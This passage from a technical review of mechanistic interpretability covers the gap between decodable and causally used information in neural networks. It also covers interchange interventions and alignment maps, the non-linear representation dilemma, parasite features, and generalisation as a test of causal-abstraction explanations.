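Information can also contribute to a computation without being necessary for it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of nesting depth correlated at 0.67 with the true depth, yet removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy by 0.967, while blocking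 a random connection lowered it by 0.014. However, further tests on the attention layer's queries and keys indicated that the depth directions do help determine where attention goes.

A large effect can also mislead. Harding points out that removing one property's directions can change what probes find about another property if the two sets of directions overlap, and some overlap is unavoidable when there are more properties than dimensions. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by giving the word-prediction layer the true labels and retraining it. When they had removed coarse parts of speech, retraining raised the layer's accuracy to 97.3%, so the labels were enough to make up for the damage. When they had removed dependency labels, accuracy reached only 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information too.

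Whether a network uses a property also depends on the inputs. Removing information about phrase ends did not reduce BERT's accuracy when it could see the words. When the words were hidden, the removal lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for removing random directions. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on hidden determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on hidden nouns only from 43% to 34%. Harding accordingly defines use relative to a task and an input. A researcher who calls information unused must specify the inputs, much as calling it usable requires specifying an observer.

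### Does usability limit use?

Usable information might set an upper limit on what a network uses, even if the network need not use it. Lasri and colleagues call extractability necessary but not sufficient for use, citing the data processing inequality. Elazar and colleagues likewise write that a model cannot use information that a probe predicts no better than chance. If they are right, finding zero usable information would be enough to rule out use, and no intervention would be needed.

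The later layers compute the network's output scores $O$ from $R_\ell$, so an unlimited observer can get no more information about $Y$ from $O$ than from $R_\ell$, and $I(Y;O)\le I(Y;R_\ell)$. But both teams used linear probes, and V-information for linear readouts does not have to satisfy this inequality. In the magnitude code, for example, a linear readout finds 0 bits about $|h|$, although the next layer easily computes it.

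Huang and Chang (2025) found experimental evidence of the same problem in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer to count objects, then took an object's vector from a picture of two objects and substituted it for the same object's vector in a picture of that object alone. In the middle layers, this changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, even though linear probes could not read the count accurately there. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate but the swap had no effect. The swapped vector may have carried only partial signals that later layers combined into a count, so the network was not necessarily using the count itself.

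Observers defined by the later layers do set a limit, provided that use means information a linear readout can find in the output scores. In most classifiers and language models, these scores are an affine function of the last hidden layer (after any rescaling). A linear readout of the scores is then also a linear readout of that layer, and both classes contain it:

$$I_{\mathcal A}(O\to Y)\le I_{\mathcal F_\ell}(R_\ell\to Y)\le I_{\mathcal W_\ell}(R_\ell\to Y).$$

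The limit can be far above the amount of information in the network's answers. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example in which a label $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the score for answer 0 is always 0, and the score for answer 1 is $Z-2$. The second score is always lower, so the network always answers 0 and its answer carries no information about the label. Yet the second score determines the label, so the usable information is 1 bit relative to both classes.

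They also tested whether a real model, Pythia-1.4B, loses information when it turns its final state into scores. The model had to recall which of six items the prompt had paired with a given name. On 193 questions that it got wrong, a decoder trained on the final state chose the right item 14% of the time, and one trained on the scores did so 18% of the time, with almost the same log loss. The test is weak because there were only 20 training examples per item, but it gives no sign that the last step discards the answer.

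The limit fails for both classes if "use" means that changing the property changes the output. In the earlier example with inputs $h$ and $t$, changing $|h|$ alone always changes the output $d$, yet there are 0 bits of usable information about $|h|$ under the frozen class.

The architecture class recovers the full bit there, but it can fail elsewhere. Suppose $T$ and $Y$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The representation is $r=2T+Y$, and the rest of the network is a single ReLU unit that outputs $r$ unchanged. The output then determines $Y$ and changes whenever $Y$ does. As $r$ goes from 0 to 3, $Y$ alternates between 0 and 1. With only one ReLU unit, the readout's probability for $Y=1$ cannot both rise and fall as $r$ increases, whatever the weights. At best, the observer is certain at $r=0$ and $r=3$ and undecided in between, which gives no more than 0.5 bits.

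A zero from the frozen class therefore does not rule out use, and even the architecture class can understate it.

### From use to a causal role

A successful intervention may not show how the network normally operates. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia-1.4B's hidden state towards the item that a probe had decoded. At the end of training, this raised the model's accuracy on the recall task from 0.323 to 0.753. The later layers therefore respond to that direction, but the researchers note that this does not show that the unmodified model uses it.

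*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* argues that the field needs explicit rules for moving from one kind of evidence to the next. It sets out five separate questions in order: what a layer contains, whether later computation uses it, what role it plays, how the roles fit together, and which findings hold across conditions and networks. The answers can also depend on how researchers take their measurements.

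The paper uses songbirds to show why a part's causal relevance does not establish its role. Briefly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Suddenly silencing the region also disturbs downstream circuits, so the effect does not cleanly measure what the region does. Networks have the opposite problem when researchers remove an attention head and later components partly compensate, which makes the head seem less important than it was.

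The proposed remedy is to state in advance what a component does, then predict which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged. Lasri and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. They reasoned that removing information about grammatical number should hurt performance at the noun only before BERT passes that information on, and at the blank only afterwards. Their results fit this prediction, with the change occurring around layers 8 and 9.

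## The same problem in causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends this kind of prediction to a whole algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and changes both in the same way. If their outputs always change alike, the algorithm counts as a description of what the network does. The dispute over probe complexity applies here too, even though this test relies on interventions, because the researcher has to choose the matching function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this function can be anything, nearly every network passes the test for nearly every algorithm.

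### Interchange interventions and alignment maps

One of their tasks, hierarchical equality, presents four objects and asks whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two, where the relation is "same" or "different":

$$y=\bigl[(x_1=x_2)=(x_3=x_4)\bigr].$$

One algorithm for this task first works out two variables, whether each pair matches, and then compares them.

An interchange intervention tests whether a network does the same. The researcher runs a "source" input, records the value of one variable, and puts that value into a run on a different "base" input. Suppose the base is A, A, B, C. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". In the source D, E, F, F, the first pair does not match. Putting that value into the base run sets both pairs to "no match", which changes the algorithm's answer to "yes". If the network has the same variable,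 swapping the corresponding part of its activations should also change its answer to "yes".

The alignment map $\phi$ determines what the corresponding part is. It is an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates, and the researcher assigns a block of these to each variable. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations for the base and the source, the swap produces

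$$h'=\phi^{-1}\bigl(\text{the variable's block of }\phi(h_s),\ \text{the other coordinates of }\phi(h_b)\bigr).$$

The network's later layers then compute an output from $h'$. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which this output matches the algorithm's output.

Researchers usually find $\phi$ with distributed alignment search. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the method rotates both activation vectors, swaps the chosen subspace and rotates back. Training adjusts the alignment until the outputs agree, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed.

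### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task describes every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some activation makes the later layers choose that output without a tie.
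4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The swaps may only use values that arise from actual inputs, possibly after other swaps. The second assumption is injectivity, which Nikolaou and colleagues proved for decoder-only transformers. The third can fail when a network's last layer is so narrow that some outputs can never be the most likely, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models can still produce nearly all of their tokens.

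A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a network decides whether two signs agree, and the proposed algorithm stores the first sign in a variable before comparing it with the second. The four inputs are $(+,+)$, $(+,-)$, $(-,+)$ and $(-,-)$. The layer has two neurons and gives each input a different activation, so $\phi$ can send the four activations to $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$, $(3,3)$ and $(4,4)$. The first coordinate stands for the variable, and the second is the spare one. Either coordinate identifies the input, and therefore both signs.

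Now take input 3 as the source and input 1 as the base. The swap gives $(3,1)$, which no input produces. The algorithm takes a minus from input 3 and a plus from input 1, so its answer is "disagree". We haven't yet fixed which activation $(3,1)$ stands for, so we can choose any unused one that makes the later layers answer "disagree". The third assumption guarantees that one exists, and there are infinitely many because a small enough change to an activation doesn't overturn a clear choice. Once we have done this for all twelve mixed pairs like $(3,1)$, every swap agrees with the algorithm.

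The same procedure would work for an algorithm that stored the second sign instead. In either case, $\phi$ is a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only supplies activations that trigger each output. The general proof builds such a table layer by layer. There are always unused activations left, because the inputs and swaps produce only countably many vectors and there are uncountably many activations to choose from.

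### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem does not show that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it can. They compared three kinds of $\phi$: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear one, and a nonlinear one built from a reversible neural network whose size they could vary.

They first trained MLPs with three layers of 16 units on hierarchical equality, which the MLPs solved almost perfectly. With linear maps, the accuracy for the algorithm that compares both pairs was much lower at the third layer than at earlier layers, which suggested that the variables were easiest to find early in the network. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer. On MLPs with random weights, the most complex maps still reached over 80% accuracy.

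One algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map. The information seemed to be present in the activations, so the researchers suspect that their reversible network was too small to use it.

A related experiment is more revealing because the right answer was known. The task was to decide, given three pairs, whether the middle pair matches and at least one outer pair does too. One algorithm computes an "and" of the middle pair with each outer pair, then joins the results with an "or". Another checks the middle pair and the outer pairs separately. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer. At that layer, linear maps gave the first algorithm a nearly perfect score and the second about 0.75. When they trained a network on the second algorithm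 instead, the first scored about 0.65. Nonlinear maps nearly eliminated the difference in both cases, so a researcher using them could not have told which algorithm each network had learned.

The language models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after an introduction that mentioned Juana and Kristi. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse. Among four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained versions of all four.

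The largest model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the first, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests they had learned part of the task too.

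The untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them. They can still score perfectly because the score counts only swaps. If the source and the base are the same input, $\phi$ and its inverse cancel out, and the untrained model gives its usual wrong answer. If a network fails the ordinary task but scores highly on swaps, that is therefore a warning that the map, rather than the network, is computing the answers.

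The test sentences were new, but they reused names from the training set. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the maps on different names, even complex maps could no longer align the untrained 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still aligned perfectly under a nonlinear map and fairly well under a linear one.

### The map can do the computing

These results apply directly to using later layers as the observer. In an interchange intervention, the later layers keep their trained weights and produce the output without the fitted readout that the frozen class needs. This is about as strict as a test with the real later layers can be, but it can still give a trivial result because, as with stitching, the fitted part comes before the later layers, and a powerful $\phi$ can compute the answer itself.

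*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree exactly under matching interventions, this does not establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables, which only the alignment specifies.

Sutter and colleagues therefore define V-abstractions, in which $\phi$ must belong to a chosen class $\mathcal V$. V-information restricts predictors in the same way, and the same question arises of which class to choose. Linear maps rule out the table in the proof but may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly. Allowing all nonlinear maps makes the test uninformative. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They offer no principle for resolving it and recommend deciding case by case. They also note that researchers studying probes never settled their version of the problem.

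### Restricting the map to what later layers can read

The frozen class suggests a candidate for the missing principle, which is to accept only alignments that the trained later layers could read. There appears to be no published theorem for or against this proposal, but some of its consequences follow from the definitions.

The simplest version applies to the algorithm's variables. For a variable $Z$, it requires

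$$I_{\mathcal F_\ell}(R_\ell\to Z)\approx H(Z),$$

so that a linear readout somewhere in the later layers can recover $Z$ on ordinary inputs. This would reject an algorithm whose variables the network never makes linear, no matter how good its score for swaps. It would also wrongly reject some variables that the network does use, such as $|h|$ in the earlier example where the output depended on it but no linear readout could find it. And it places no limit on $\phi$. If both signs in the small example are linearly readable, $\phi$ can still be a table of answers.

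A stronger version would also check the activation after the swap. The readouts, fitted on ordinary inputs, would have to give the source's value for the swapped variable and the base's values for everything else. The new activation would also have to be close to activations that ordinary inputs produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives a reason for this second requirement. An intervention can open "hidden pathways", units or directions that are inactive on ordinary inputs but affect the output once the intervention activates them.

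This does not block the proof. Every mixed vector there lands on an activation that no input produces, but that activation can be extremely close to one that an input does produce. The pair $(3,1)$ requires a minus followed by a plus, and input 3 has those signs, so we can let $(3,1)$ stand for an unused activation right next to input 3's own. If the later layers are continuous and the network answers input 3 correctly, the output and every readout are right. The same construction works whenever some input has the required combination of values. The swapped activation passes every check because it is practically the activation of another input that the network handles properly, but the network did not compute which input that should be.

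An untrained network would fail the stronger version, because activations close to those it normally produces lead to its usual wrong answers. The requirement could therefore exclude networks that cannot do the task, but it would not stop a flexible map from fitting the wrong algorithm to a network that can do it.

To do that, we would have to limit how $\phi$ computes. One way is to run the trained network to the layer where the variable becomes linear, as the frozen class does, and make the swap there with a linear map, so that the trained network does all the nonlinear computation. In a magnitude code, for example, the swap would happen after the network had computed $|h|$. This blocks the proof, since a linear map cannot send each mixed vector to a separately chosen destination. Using the architecture class instead would bring the problem back, because $\phi$ could then contain layers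 with any weights, much like the reversible networks in the experiments.

### Linear maps can find false variables too

Linear maps have a problem too. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear map can combine two directions that are unrelated in the network into what looks like a single variable. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and the other steers the output.

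They illustrate this with an English language model that has one extra neuron. Its activation is $-1$ for a masculine subject and $+1$ for a feminine one, and it has no outgoing weights. Suppose another direction in the same layer controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are". On these two axes, a sentence about a man might lie at $(-1,-0.5)$ and one about a woman at $(1,-0.5)$. The second coordinate is negative in both cases because both subjects are singular.

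We can now rotate the axes by 45 degrees and treat the sum of the two coordinates as the variable. The sum is $-1.5$ for the man's sentence and $0.5$ for the woman's. The swap gives the man's sentence the woman's sum but keeps the difference between its coordinates, so it adds 1 to each and moves the sentence to $(0,0.5)$. The model now gives "are" the higher probability. The subject's gender appears to control the number of the verb, although no later layer receives anything from the gender neuron.

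Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can build such a link whenever the inputs are far enough apart and tightly enough grouped along the first direction, relative to the push required along the second. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations.

They then found such links in real models. In Pythia-1B, they trained maps to make a feminine subject produce a plural verb, a rule that no competent English speaker follows. A plain rotation had some effect, and a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates had a strong effect across the layers on sentences held out from training.

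The second case is more worrying because the variable was plausible. Someone adding 27 and 64 has to carry a one, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked for a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that records this. If a swap tells the model that there is nothing to carry, the answer should change from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. The researchers have three reasons to think that what they found was spurious:

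- The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. In a genuine case, the agreement of a verb with its subject's number, the two could line up.
- Removing the two-dimensional subspace barely affected addition. Accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the unaltered model, and removing random subspaces left it at 99.1% on average.
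- The same "carry" direction could also shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

The small loss of accuracy is the weakest evidence of the three, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal. The result also doesn't show that the model lacks a carry variable, since the model could encode one nonlinearly.

Restricting attention to what later layers read would catch the extra neuron, as long as the readouts see only what the later layers add. It would also catch some of the "interpretability illusions" that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024, where the direction that separates the inputs has no effect on the output. But an ordinary language model needs a subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", and its number to choose between "is" and "are". The later layers read both, so the direction for each would pass. The restriction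 would miss the false connection between them because it measures what the later layers can read about each one separately.

### Generalisation as a test

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the 2025 theorem but draw a different conclusion. They see it as a stronger form of an old philosophical problem. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive definition of implementation, the claim that a system implements a computation becomes trivial. Philosophers responded by requiring the system's causal structure to match the program's. The theorem shows that this requirement is also not enough if any translation between the two is allowed.

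Geiger and colleagues still accept that the network implements every such algorithm. The map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes, and they think a minimal definition of implementation should require no more. But they deny that every implementation explains something. People who explain a system usually want to predict what it will do with inputs nobody has tried, or after further training. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and we say that the child compares two relations, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child failed, we would conclude that the original explanation was wrong or too broad.

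On this view, the choice of map is partly empirical. An algorithm will help to predict new behaviour only if its variables correspond to things "native to how the system works", and Geiger and colleagues suggest this as a partial reason for preferring linear maps. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), in which variables located with linear maps helped to predict how well a model would do on unfamiliar versions of a task. This view is similar to the later-layers proposal, although Geiger and colleagues don't define "native" in terms of what later layers can read.

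The test with new names supports them, because it separated the untrained model from the trained one when the ordinary test had not. Their account of the earlier experiments is less accurate. They write that reversible neural networks could not learn the required maps, but this was true mainly for the algorithm that copies the first object. For most of the other algorithms, the networks learned maps that scored highly.

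Generalisation is also a matter of degree. Parasite features worked on sentences the map had never seen, so testing on similar examples would not have exposed them. The test needs new cases where the real and false explanations make different predictions. Even passing such a test does not identify a single algorithm. The nonlinear map worked on new names in the trained model, which shows that the alignment carries over but not that a rival algorithm would have failed.

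A different response is to make the test stricter. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, point out that interchange intervention accuracy checks only the final output, so an explanation can score perfectly even if its intermediate variables are wrong. They built ten simulated systems with known explanations, made deliberately broken versions, and compared more than thirty measures. Only causal measures reliably distinguished valid explanations from broken ones, and only if they also intervened on parts of the system that the explanation left out. The researchers combined these checks in a new measure, the causal abstraction error, which passed every test. But they constructed all the alignments by hand, so the benchmark does not show whether the measure would detect a flexible map trained to pass it.
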